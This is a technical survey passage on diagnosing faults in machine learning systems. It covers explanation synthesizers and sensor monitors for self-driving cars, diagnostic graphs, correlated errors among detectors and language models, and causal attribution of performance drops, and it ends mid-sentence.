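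A system that reports every error its monitors flag should miss the fewest. Suppose the vision monitor flags the objects in set *A* and the LiDAR monitor flags those in set *B*. Reporting everything flags *A* ∪ *B*, while always preferring the vision monitor flags only *A*. Any scrambled object outside *A* ∪ *B* is also outside *A*, so ignoring the LiDAR monitor can't reduce the number of misses. Yet in Gilpin's results, always preferring one subsystem produced less than half as many misses as reporting everything, a difference far too large to be chance with this many objects.

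Gilpin does not explain it. She discusses only why some errors remain, which she attributes to size changes small enough to look natural. In the safety setting, ADE was more inclined to classify threatening objects as errors. That could explain why there were fewer misses there, but it would normally produce more false alarms, and these fell too. It also doesn't explain the result in the second setting. Without a synthesizer to choose between them, two conflicting reports about an object may have counted as a miss. If so, the figures mainly measure how well ADE resolves conflicts rather than how many errors its monitors detect.

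Errors are also much rarer in a working vision system than in this test. If 100 labels in 10,000 were wrong, the safety setting would catch about 97 of them and raise about 950 false alarms.

The inserted errors were probably easier to catch than many real ones. In one of Gilpin's examples, the program relabelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, and the monitor rejected the label because the object was too tall. A real vision model is more likely to confuse things of similar size and shape, such as a van and a small truck. Gilpin also scrambled the labels in each frame separately, because making an error last several frames would have required tracking each object carefully. The test therefore left out labels that change over time, which were central to the Uber crash.

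In the traffic cone example, ADE correctly rejects the label, but its explanation ends with "Ignoring objects detected to the right," where there was a real pedestrian. The explanation appears to discard the detection along with the label, and a car that acted on it would be less safe than one that believed it had seen a traffic cone. In the Uber demonstration, the synthesizer discounted a bad label but kept the detection.

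Gilpin acknowledges that the mistakes she inserted had no consequences. She looked for real mistakes and hoped to examine those of leading entries in the nuScenes competitions, but most entries were not open source, and she found no trained models for the nuScenes tasks. Gilpin, Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer (2021) add in *Perception Challenge*, slides for a later project, that failure data is not available and that collecting it by driving into dangerous situations would be unethical.

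A simulator can supply crashes without anyone staging them on a road. *MoDitector* (Wang, 2025) searches for simulated driving scenarios in which an error in one chosen module causes the whole system to fail. Across four modules and four kinds of scenario, it found about 217 such cases, while the best rival method found 79. Because the faulty module in each scenario is known, an engineer could check whether a synthesizer discounts the right subsystem. The engineer could also measure whether the warning came early enough to prevent the crash.

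### Problems with the priorities

Gilpin's hierarchy does not include people outside the car. In the demonstration, Herzberg counts only as a large moving object that might harm the passenger. The synthesizer still recommends avoiding her, but only because of her size and movement. A small child might not count as large, and the rule would not class someone who has fallen in the road and is not moving as a threat. The actual crash did not injure the person in the car, so it could have counted as acceptable under a hierarchy that covers only passengers.

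Gilpin's formal definition of a threat is too narrow even for passengers, because it omits stationary objects such as a parked truck, which a car can hit. She writes elsewhere in the chapter that a car should stop for any large object in the road that it can't identify. The definition is also too broad, because it counts a bus travelling safely in the next lane as a threat if the bus is large, near and moving. In heavy traffic, the passenger would almost never count as safe.

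An engineer could narrow the rule to objects whose predicted path crosses the car's. This would exclude the bus, but the rule would then depend on path predictions. Uber's software also used them, and wrong predictions delayed its detection of the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact. Gilpin's cruder rule uses no path predictions, so it is more robust to that fault, but it raises many more false alarms.

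A car that stops normally at a red light fails the constant-velocity requirement at some point while braking. Under Gilpin's formula, the passenger is safe when the conditions hold, but not necessarily in danger when they don't. The synthesizer nevertheless treats an unmet condition as a violation, even when the car is braking normally.

The problem is worse in an emergency. If there is a threat ahead, continuing at the same speed breaks one of the two main conditions, and braking hard breaks both. The goal tree can only return "safe" or "not safe", so it gives no reason to prefer braking. Permitting a change of speed when there is a threat would fix this case. A more general solution would compare the likely harm from each action, which requires predictions and probabilities that the triples do not contain.

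Gilpin accepts that people have to set the priorities by hand. She considers passenger safety a straightforward first priority for a self-driving car, but notes that choosing between outside factors can lead to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill one group of people or another. She suggests that a system might learn its priorities from human feedback, including individual passengers' preferences.

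But most pedestrian cases do not involve such a dilemma. In Tempe, earlier braking would have protected Herzberg at little risk to the operator. An engineer could put "do not hit people" at the top of the list without first deciding what to do in the rare cases where it conflicts with the passenger's safety. Priorities learned from passengers would probably still neglect pedestrians' interests, because pedestrians are not there to give feedback.

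### Beyond the car

Gilpin says the synthesizer can be used without the rest of ADE. It needs several pieces of information about the same thing and priorities with rules attached. If the information doesn't overlap, the synthesizer has nothing to compare and can only summarize.

The lender with the false zeros could use a synthesizer, because its range check passes while its approval rate jumps. Suppose its top priority is never to lend on an unknown payment history, and a rule treats histories as unknown if the share of zeros changes by more than ten percentage points overnight. If the false zeros trigger that rule, the priority is violated. The synthesizer then discounts the feature table and recommends holding new approvals, giving the change in the share of zeros as the reason.

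An ordinary alarm on the share of zeros would have caught this fault too. A synthesizer is more useful when many checks affect one decision and often conflict, because engineers can rank a few goals instead of writing a separate rule for every combination of alarms.

Gilpin has continued to develop the idea. *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal, 2021) presents ADE as a way to reconcile critical conflicts under uncertainty. It keeps the synthesizer and the priority hierarchy, and describes the subsystems' explanations as a language for debugging. *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023), a one-page paper, reports no new experiment but outlines extensions to robots and other agents besides cars, and to reasoning that combines neural networks with symbolic rules. It also proposes adding layers of information to an explanation, including how confident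 a subsystem is in it. This could help with the missing probabilities if the synthesizer's rules could use the confidence information.

Two of Gilpin's later projects address other weaknesses of the original tests. *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules* relates to the problem of writing rules by hand, and *DANGER* is a framework for generating dangerous scenes to test how robust a machine learning system is.

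## Working out which part is at fault

A failed check usually narrows the search to a few parts rather than one. If a car's vision model reports a clear lane and its LiDAR reports an object ahead, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Gilpin's explanation synthesizer chooses between them by testing their facts against ranked goals. An older method, developed partly for troubleshooting electronic circuits, combines the results of several checks to work out which faults could have produced them.

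### Conflicts and diagnoses

Doctors and mechanics often diagnose by recalling what caused similar symptoms before. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, set out an alternative, known as consistency-based diagnosis, that needs only a description of how the system behaves when its parts are healthy. If an observation contradicts that description, at least one part must be faulty. A conflict set is a set of parts that cannot all be healthy, given the observations. A diagnosis is a set of parts that includes at least one member of every conflict set, and from which no part can be removed without missing a conflict set.

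Suppose that vision disagrees with LiDAR and with radar, while LiDAR and radar agree. The conflict sets are {vision, LiDAR} and {vision, radar}, and there are two diagnoses:

- {vision}, which belongs to both conflict sets
- {LiDAR, radar}, which takes one member from each

The set {vision, LiDAR} also contains a member of each conflict set, but it isn't a diagnosis because vision alone is enough. The second diagnosis is still possible even though LiDAR and radar agree, because they could both be wrong in the same way.

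When vision disagrees with both LiDAR and radar, most people would blame vision, and a short calculation supports them. If each sensor reports only whether the lane is clear, and is wrong 5% of the time independently of the others, then vision alone is wrong in 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 4.5% of cases. LiDAR and radar are both wrong while vision is right in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.24%. Vision is therefore wrong in 95% of such disagreements. But this result depends on the assumption of independence, which does not follow from the logic of conflict sets.

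With vision and LiDAR alone, there is one conflict set and two diagnoses, {vision} and {LiDAR}, which are equally likely on these figures. Comparing the two sensors can therefore reveal a fault but can't show which sensor is at fault. A check on a single sensor can provide that evidence without a third sensor. For example, if the position the LiDAR reports for an object jumps thirty metres in a tenth of a second, a check on the LiDAR alone fails. That gives the conflict set {LiDAR}, so every diagnosis must now include the LiDAR.

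Correct outputs can also help locate a fault. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) uses the example of a circuit with three multipliers and two adders. Adder 1 sums the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and adder 2 sums those of multipliers 2 and 3. Each multiplier should output 6 and each adder 12. Adder 2 does output 12, but adder 1 outputs 10.

The wrong output means that multiplier 1, multiplier 2 and adder 1 cannot all be healthy. The correct output reveals a less obvious conflict. If multiplier 1 and adder 1 were healthy, multiplier 2 would have to output 4. If multiplier 3 and adder 2 were healthy too, the second total would be 10, but it is 12, so those four parts cannot all be healthy. The four remaining diagnoses are a fault in adder 1, a fault in multiplier 1, faults in both multipliers 2 and 3, and faults in both multiplier 2 and adder 2.

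De Kleer and Williams's program then proposes the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty on average. In this example, that is the output of multiplier 1, which distinguishes between the two diagnoses that involve a single part.

The method doesn't need a list of the ways a part can break, so it can locate a fault that nobody anticipated. It does need a good description of the healthy system. The lender's mistake lay between two steps, so an engineer who listed only the steps as possible faults would have missed it. De Kleer and Williams allow for broken connections, so the engineer could list each connection as a separate part.

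Their program also assumes that a value stays the same once someone has measured it, which excludes intermittent faults such as the changing labels in the Uber crash.

### Diagnostic graphs

Engineers can describe exactly what an adder should do, but nobody can list the correct objects for every possible camera image. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) therefore treat each module of a car's perception software as a black box and compare the modules' outputs.

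A diagnostic graph shows the ways each module and output can fail, and links every test to the failures it might reveal. It can also include prior knowledge, such as that a module is faulty if its output is wrong.

What a passed test proves depends on the kind of test:

- A strict test fails whenever anything it covers is faulty. If LiDAR and radar pass, both are healthy, and vision must be at fault.
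- A weak test fails if some of the things it covers are faulty, but may pass if all of them are. If LiDAR and radar pass, they are either both right or both wrong.
- A still weaker test may pass whatever is faulty, so a pass proves nothing.

Comparing two detectors gives at best a weak test if they can make the same mistake.

A graph is *k*-diagnosable if the test results always identify the faults correctly, provided that there are no more than *k* of them. The idea comes from research in the 1960s on computers whose processors test one another, and Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, applied it to perception. For *n* possible failures and weak tests that each cover two of them, the graph is *k*-diagnosable if:

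- *k* ≤ (*n* − 1)/2
- every failure comes under at least *k* tests
- for each *q* from 0 to *k* − 1, every group of *n* − 2*k* + *q* failures shares tests with more than *q* failures outside the group

The first condition means that locating one faulty sensor takes at least three sensors, and locating two takes at least five. The third condition prevents the tests from forming isolated clusters. Suppose an engineer has six sensors in two groups of three and compares each sensor with the other two in its group. The first two conditions hold for *k* = 2, but the third fails. If two sensors in one group make the same mistake, the results look the same as if only the third were wrong, so the engineer cannot count on locating two faults.

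### Results in a driving simulator

Antonante and colleagues tested the approach on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They monitored four modules: the camera, LiDAR and radar detectors, and the sensor fusion module that combines their results. Each module's output could have three kinds of error: a missing or invented obstacle, an obstacle more than 2.5 metres out of place, or an obstacle of the wrong class. That makes twelve possible output failures and four possible module failures. Eighteen tests compared every pair of outputs for each kind of error.

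This graph is 5-diagnosable with strict tests and 3-diagnosable with weak tests, while the weakest tests give no guarantee. The guarantees cover fewer faulty modules than these numbers suggest, because a faulty module and its wrong output count as two failures. Two faulty modules produce at least four failures, so the guarantee for weak tests covers only one faulty module.

The researchers compared three ways of finding the part at fault. One searches for the smallest set of failures that explains the failed tests. Another uses a factor graph to combine the test results with probabilities learned from examples and find the most likely set of failures. The third trains a neural network on the graph to predict the failures directly.

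In the probabilistic model, each failure *i* has a chance *d*ᵢ of setting off a test when it is present and a chance *a*ᵢ of doing so falsely when it is absent. The chance that the test passes is

P(pass) = product of (1 − *d*ᵢ) over the failures present × product of (1 − *a*ᵢ) over those absent

Suppose *d* is 90% and *a* is 2% for both the camera and the LiDAR. If only the camera is faulty, the test passes 0.1 × 0.98 = 9.8% of the time. If both are faulty, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But if both miss the same pedestrian, their outputs match and the test passes. The formula therefore suits unrelated errors much better than shared ones.

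Two simple rules served as comparisons. The first treats everything covered by a failed test as faulty. The second, a priority rule, treats the less reliable source as faulty, with radar ranked first, then fusion, LiDAR and camera. The table gives accuracy on 165 test snapshots. Its last column is for the easier task of detecting that something is wrong, averaged over outputs and modules.

| Method | All failures identified | Output failures | Module failures | Any fault detected |
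|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Best neural network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Priority rule | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of failures | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything | 84.8% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

Out of 2,640 verdicts, the factor graph got 24 more right than the priority rule, but the priority rule did better on module failures. When the researchers linked the tests at two successive moments, the factor graph did slightly better on module failures too, at 83.7% against 82.7%.

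The accuracy figures also overstate performance because most outputs were healthy. Only 146 of the 1,980 output verdicts concerned a real failure, so a monitor that never reported one would have been 92.6% accurate. The factor graph was 96.7% accurate, but it found only 98 of the 146 failures, missing a third, and reported 17 that had not occurred. The training and test snapshots also came from the same ten kinds of scenario, which probably made the task easier.

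The simple rules were better at detecting that something was wrong, because the factor graph can treat a lone failed test as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues conclude that a simple rule is enough for detection and that the factor graph is better for identifying the fault. The factor graph took under a millisecond per snapshot, so a car could easily run both.

In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the test comparing them failed. The monitor correctly identified the camera as faulty 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop, but the monitor did not control the brakes. Then the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's. For a few metres, the camera and LiDAR both missed it. Because their outputs agreed, no test failed, and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again.

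### When detectors fail together

The deer went unreported because two detectors failed at once. Engineers call such failures common-cause failures when they share a cause. For example, fog can affect several sensors, or two models can learn from the same incorrect labels.

If three detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, all three miss the same pedestrian in 0.05³ = 0.0125% of cases. If a tenth of each detector's misses instead come from a cause that affects all three, that cause alone makes them all miss in 0.5% of cases, and coincidence adds about 0.01%.

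| | Independent misses | A tenth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three miss | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| At least two miss, so a majority vote is wrong | 0.73% | 1.09% |
| Share of the vote's misses in which all three agree | 2% | 47% |

The majority vote still does much better than a single detector. Shared misses mainly change the kind of mistake it makes. If the misses were independent, comparing the detectors' outputs would nearly always reveal a wrong vote, because one detector would disagree. With shared misses, all the detectors agree in almost half of the cases where the vote is wrong.

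Shared errors also affect the earlier example, in which vision disagreed with LiDAR and radar. If a tenth of LiDAR and radar errors have a cause common to both sensors, the chance that vision is at fault falls from 95% to 87%.

The best large-scale evidence on shared errors comes from language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

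This figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question. It is the right figure for judging a comparison test, because two wrong models that give the same answer will pass. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

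Letting one model weigh the other's answer may not solve this. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that when outside sources are wrong equally often, a language model adopts more errors from a source whose mistakes resemble its own.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

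A camera and a LiDAR measure different physical quantities, so their errors probably overlap less than those of language models, which learn from overlapping text. But a car's fusion module takes its inputs from the detectors, so its agreement with one of them is only weak evidence that the detector is right.

### Evidence from outside the group

Weather stations have the same difficulty when neighbouring instruments fail together. A rain gauge blocked by dust reports zero, which, like the lender's false zeros, can pass for a correct reading because zero is also the most common correct one. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, found that comparing a gauge with its neighbours works well for detecting isolated blockages but poorly for large clusters, such as a dust storm might cause.

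One of Tematelewo's remedies is to search for the smallest set of faulty gauges across the whole network. In a worked example with five gauges, A and B are blocked and report no rain for five days. The search finds two equally small diagnoses, {A, B} and {A, D}. Comparing the gauges can't decide between them, but D recorded rain on four of the days and a blocked gauge records none, so the answer is {A, B}. Two other versions gradually reduce the weight of suspect gauges instead of declaring each one healthy or faulty, and these outperformed the existing methods on clustered faults.

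A robot can also gather new evidence by moving. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) simulated a single-camera spacecraft near an asteroid. The possible faults were a damaged lens, too much motion in the scene, and too few visible features. For each fault, the system predicts measurements such as image sharpness and the number of features found. It then makes the turn that should best distinguish the faults, with a penalty for straying too far from the planned path, and updates the probability of each fault with Bayes' rule.

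All the methods tested identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the version that chose its movements identified mild ones. This avoids the need for a second sensor, but engineers must predict what each fault looks like, which Reiter's approach does not require. Han and colleagues also assume that only one fault is present at a time.

Knowing which parts depend on which also helps locate a fault. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a monitor for automated shuttles. When a sensor fails, the monitor ignores alarms from the localization and perception modules that depend on it. In one test, a localization check reacted faster than the sensor's own check, so the monitor briefly identified localization as the source of the fault. Such a rule can also hide a second, unrelated fault in a dependent module until someone repairs the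 sensor.

### Choosing between diagnosis, voting and priorities

The methods differ mainly in what an engineer has to know before the failure.

| Method | What it needs in advance | When it blames the wrong part |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest diagnosis | The parts each check depends on, and what healthy behaviour looks like | Several parts share an error, and a smaller set of healthy parts would also explain the results |
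| Probabilistic diagnosis | The same, plus failure rates, test error rates and shared causes | The rates come from different conditions, or the model omits a shared cause |
| Majority vote | At least three estimates of the same thing, with mostly independent errors | Most of the sources make the same mistake |
| Priority rule | A ranking of the sources | The preferred source is the faulty one |

A priority rule is the only one of these methods that can choose between two sensors without further evidence. Its results on Apollo show that a good ranking can compete with much more elaborate methods. But a fixed ranking still favors the preferred sensor even when it repeatedly contradicts every other source. Voting takes those contradictions into account but gives every source equal weight.

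Diagnosis has the advantage that it can keep more than one explanation open. Suppose vision reports a pedestrian, while LiDAR and radar report a clear lane. Voting would identify vision as faulty, as would a ranking that puts radar first. Probabilistic diagnosis also gives vision as the most likely fault, but using the figures above and assuming some shared errors, it leaves a 13% chance that LiDAR and radar have both missed a pedestrian, which is high enough to justify slowing down.

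The 13% is only as accurate as the estimate of shared errors used to calculate it, and engineers rarely have enough real failures to make that estimate. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) offers an open-source toolkit that adds artificial faults to recorded camera images, LiDAR points and radar scans. Engineers could use these altered recordings to measure how well a monitor locates a known fault. To learn how often sensors fail together, they would also need to record how the same snowfall or spray affects all of them at once.

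## Tracing a fall in performance to its cause

With a prediction service, unlike a moving car, engineers usually have time to rerun yesterday's inputs with one thing changed, so they can test a suspected cause as well as name it.

### From an alarm to a suspect

Suppose the lender's alarm goes off because approvals have jumped from 61% to 70% of applications. An engineer can start by computing the approval rate for each group of applicants. If the lender buys its payment records from two bureaus and only one has renamed its column, the whole jump will be among applicants whose records came from that bureau.

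Events outside the system also tend to affect some groups more than others. A national holiday, for example, changes sales in one country. In one of Leest and colleagues' focus groups, a team described a case where every customer group changed at once, some with more false positives and others with more false negatives. This suggested a fault inside the system, and the cause turned out to be an upstream outage.

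Next, the engineer follows the lineage upstream from the approvals and compares each step's output with last week's. The predicted chances of default are too low, and the feature table contains only zeros. The bureau's file contains ordinary payment records under an unfamiliar column name, so the fault must lie between the file and the table. Without a lineage graph, which most of the focus groups lacked, the engineer has to work out this path from memory or by reading code.

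The design by Shankar and Parameswaran, which scores how unusual each column is, also uses the lineage to rank possible causes. It multiplies the score of each group of columns by the scores of the steps between it and the predictions. Suppose two source tables both score 5, but one feeds a set of features that scores 4 and the other feeds a set that scores 0.2. Their products are 20 and 1, so the engineer starts with the first table. A disturbance that dies out halfway along the pipeline probably did not cause the bad predictions. But multiplying also favours steps far upstream. If three steps in a row each score 2, the products are 2, 4 and 8 from last to first, and the earliest step ranks highest even if the fault is in the last one.

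Detecting data that have stopped changing requires a different score. Shankar and Parameswaran take a column's mean each day and measure how much the recent means vary. When a table goes stale, this variation drops to zero, which is unusual for a column whose mean normally changes. A column that is meant to stay constant doesn't stand out, because its variation was always near zero.

At the company whose app lost its sound, the job that prepared user features had once failed for weeks. The models kept reading old features and did badly on people who had recently signed up. The scores showed that the user columns contained more and more empty values and were stale for users in a large region.

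The engineer also looks for something else that changed when the measurements did, such as new code or a new setting. At a company that releases twenty changes a day, nearly one an hour, a release will often coincide with a jump by chance. The change that caused the jump may also be missing from the list. The lender's release log for that night is empty because the bureau made the change. To find it, the lender needs a record of the column names in each incoming file.

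### Replaying the same inputs

To test the suspicion, the engineer copies the bureau's file, restores the old column name, runs the nightly job on the copy and scores the same applicants again. If approvals come out at 63%, the renamed column accounts for seven of the nine points, and something else, perhaps the spring advertising campaign, accounts for the other two. If approvals stay at 70%, the new name is probably a coincidence.

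When the engineer suspects new code, they replay the day with the old code. In either case, the applicants, the model and the approval rules must stay the same, so the company has to keep its old inputs. Those inputs take up a lot of space, and Shankar once worked at a start-up that had to purge its logs every few months. She and Parameswaran suggest keeping random samples, or histograms of each column. A replay needs individual records, so it can use a random sample but not a histogram.

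### Sharing out a fall between several causes

The lender can restore a column name to test whether the renaming caused the fall, but it can't bring back last year's applicants or end a recession. For changes like these, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, set out a way to calculate how much each cause contributed.

Their method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph splits the joint distribution of the data into mechanisms, one for each variable:

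P(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = P(*X*₁ | its direct causes) × … × P(*X*ₙ | its direct causes)

For the lender, one mechanism might be how income depends on age, and another how default depends on age, income and missed payments. The method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and measures the effect of each replacement. Budhathoki and colleagues used it to explain a change in a variable, such as a shop's average stock, and *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a change in a model's performance.

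Take an invented case with two mechanisms, the mix of applicants and the relation between their features and default. The share of applicants under 25 rises from 10% to 30%. A recession also makes default harder to predict, so the model's accuracy falls from 65% to 58.5% for applicants under 25 and from 90% to 88.5% for everyone else. This gives four possible values for overall accuracy:

| | Old relation | New relation |
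|---|---|---|
| Old applicants | 87.5% | 85.5% |
| New applicants | 82.5% | 79.5% |

Accuracy has fallen by 8 points, from 87.5% to 79.5%. The new mix of applicants alone would have lowered it by 5 points, and the new relation alone by 2. The remaining point comes from the combination, because the recession reduced accuracy most for young people and there are now more of them. The drop attributed to each change therefore depends on which change the calculation applies first.

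| Order of replacement | Cost of new applicants | Cost of new relation |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants, then relation | 5 | 3 |
| Relation, then applicants | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 5.5 | 2.5 |

These averages are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. They add up to the total change. A mechanism that did not change gets zero, and one that improved performance gets a share with the opposite sign. With more than two mechanisms, the average covers every possible order. Ten mechanisms give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations to evaluate, so larger graphs need approximations.

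Two of the four accuracy figures describe situations that never occurred. Zhang and colleagues estimate such figures by reweighting the old records. Matching the new mix of applicants means giving each old record a weight of 30/10 = 3 if the applicant was under 25 and 70/90 ≈ 0.78 otherwise. When there are many features, the weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish old records from new ones.

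The method also needs outcomes from the new period to measure the new relation, so the lender could not calculate the shares for months.

### What a wrong causal graph does

Zhang and colleagues assume that the engineer knows the causal graph and has recorded every variable in it. They also assume that the mechanisms change independently of one another, and that every kind of case in the new data also occurs in the old data. If the lender's new records included applicants under 25 but its old records did not, no weighting of the old records could match the new ones.

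Two samples from the same mechanism also differ by chance, so a simple calculation gives a small share to mechanisms that did not change. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore first test whether a variable differs between the two periods after accounting for its direct causes. If it doesn't, they pool the two samples and set its share to zero.

The direction of the arrows matters more. Suppose a simple model diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever. Fever occurs in 60% of patients with flu and 10% of patients without it. In winter, the share of patients with flu rises from 10% to 30%, and the model's accuracy falls from 87% to 81%.

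Flu causes fever, so the correct graph has an arrow from flu to fever. Only the flu rate has changed, so all 6 points of the fall are attributed to it. If the engineer instead draws the arrow from fever to flu, because the model predicts in that direction, the mechanisms become the share of patients with a fever and the chance of flu in patients with and without one. The share with a fever has risen from 15% to 25%, and the chance of flu among them has risen from 40% to 72%. Both mechanisms seem to have changed, with 3.4 and 2.6 points attributed to them, so the engineer might look for a change in the disease that never happened.

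Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation in which only the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed. With the correct graph, the method attributed none of the change to the inputs. With the reversed graph, it divided the change between both mechanisms. Data from normal operation often can't show which way an arrow in the graph points, so engineers need knowledge of the process or an experiment to determine its direction.

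Later methods relax some of these requirements. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) combines reweighting with regression and shows how to calculate the statistical uncertainty of the shares. It still assumes that no unrecorded variable affects both a cause and its effect. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) doesn't require a detailed causal graph. It looks for sizeable groups of people for whom performance has fallen sharply, and for the variables whose shifts explain the fall. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the Shapley method to models that outline structures in medical images.

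*ShapShift* (2026) explains changes in a model's predictions rather than its accuracy, which suits a lender that has to wait for outcomes. But a correct graph is still needed, and *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes the method by Budhathoki and colleagues as starting from one.

### When the records change but the customers do not

The lender's false zeros would make a Shapley calculation give the wrong cause even with a correct graph of how people come to default. Everyone now has a zero, so the recorded inputs have changed. The recorded relation between missed payments and default has changed too, because the people with a zero now include some who missed four payments, so a larger share of that group defaults. The calculation would attribute the fall in performance partly to a change in applicants and partly to a change in that relation,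 although the applicants and their behaviour are the same.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from changes in how the pipeline records it, and shows what happens when an engineer mistakes one for the other. The paper's model predicts which users of a music service will stop subscribing. In one test, the researchers increased the share of users who rarely listen. In another, they set the recorded activity of half the users to zero to imitate a failure in a join, a step that combines two tables.

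The table gives the average error of three estimates of the model's F1 score. Reweighting assumes that the users changed, and matching assumes that only the records changed.

| What changed | Assume the old score still holds | Reweight old records | Match new records to old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is right, but when the assumption is wrong, the estimate is worse than assuming that nothing has changed. Neither method helps when both things change at once.

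Their own method reproduces the fault on old records with known outcomes. The lender could use it like this:

1. Take last year's applicants, whose repayments are known.
2. Set their missed payments to zero, as the broken job does.
3. Reweight the applicants to match today's, using only features that the fault did not touch, such as age and income.
4. Run the model on these records and compare its predictions with the known repayments. This estimates its performance today.
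5. Repeat the test without the false zeros. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing the job.

Lineage can locate a broken step but can't show how much the fault lowers performance. A failed join that empties a whole group of columns may do less harm than a short delay in one important feature. The repair estimate helps a team with several faults decide which to fix first.

The estimated gain from a repair differs from a Shapley share. In the invented case, if both changes were repairable faults, reversing the change in applicants today would gain 6 points and reversing the change in the relation would gain 3. These gains add up to 9, while the Shapley shares of 5.5 and 2.5 add up to 8, because either repair would also remove the extra point caused by the combination. The gains are more useful for choosing the next repair, though the shares better describe what happened.

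The researchers tested the method on twelve public datasets and on records of subscriptions, taxi trips and loans, with simulated faults such as missing fields, failed joins and stale tables. Modelling both sources of change generally improved the estimates. In the main experiments, however, they gave the method a correct list of the faults, which a real team would have to find. The method also assumes that people with the same unaffected features behave as they did before, so a recession would make its estimates wrong.

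### Repairing one component at a time

A fall in performance is harder to trace in a pipeline with several learned models, because each model works on the imperfect output of the one before. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) had people correct one component's output, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output.

They studied a system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the image. A language model, an older statistical kind that can't use the image, turns the words into 500 possible captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and picks one. Online workers rated captions for 1,000 images before and after the repairs, which were as follows:

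- For the detector, workers added missing objects and activities to the word list and removed wrong ones.
- For the language model, they marked captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and the researchers removed these.
- For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions.

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
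| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the detector, which the system's designers had expected to be the best place to improve. The gains from the three separate repairs add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from repairing everything, so on average the repairs hardly interfered with one another.

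The averages hide cases in which correcting a component's output made the caption worse. For one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly included "computer" in its list of words. When workers removed the word, the caption got worse, because the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead. Correcting only the activities in the detector's list lowered the share of satisfactory captions slightly, from 57.8% to 57.1%, because the language model produced phrases such as "a woman holding an office". Correcting only the objects raised the share to 69.1%, more than correcting both did.

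Another caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had output the word with a low score, the language model had generated an odd sentence containing it, and the reranker had ranked that sentence first. Any of the three components could have prevented the mistake, so it has no single source.

A person who picks the best of ten captions in place of the reranker, with the photograph in view, rejects many errors that the detector or the language model made. The gain of 15.8 points therefore shows how much a better final choice would help, which a team needs to know to improve the system, but it doesn't show how many errors the reranker caused.

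For 19.2% of the images, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten, so no reranker could have captioned them well without better input. The full set of repairs and ratings cost $1,850, which is cheap compared with building three better components to find out which one matters. But the method only works where people can read and correct what passes between components, which they couldn't do with a list of a thousand internal values. The repairs were also close to perfect, so real improvements to a component will probably bring smaller gains.

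### Explanations from a car's log

After a crash, the police, insurers and injured people want to know whether the driver or the machine was responsible. To answer this, Gilpin built a program that explains a car's behaviour from its log. She drove a simulated car around a motorway exit modelled on one in Massachusetts and recorded four runs in which it skidded. The simulation logged readings such as braking, steering and wheel speed every 0.005 seconds, in a format like that of a real car's internal network.

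The program works in four steps:

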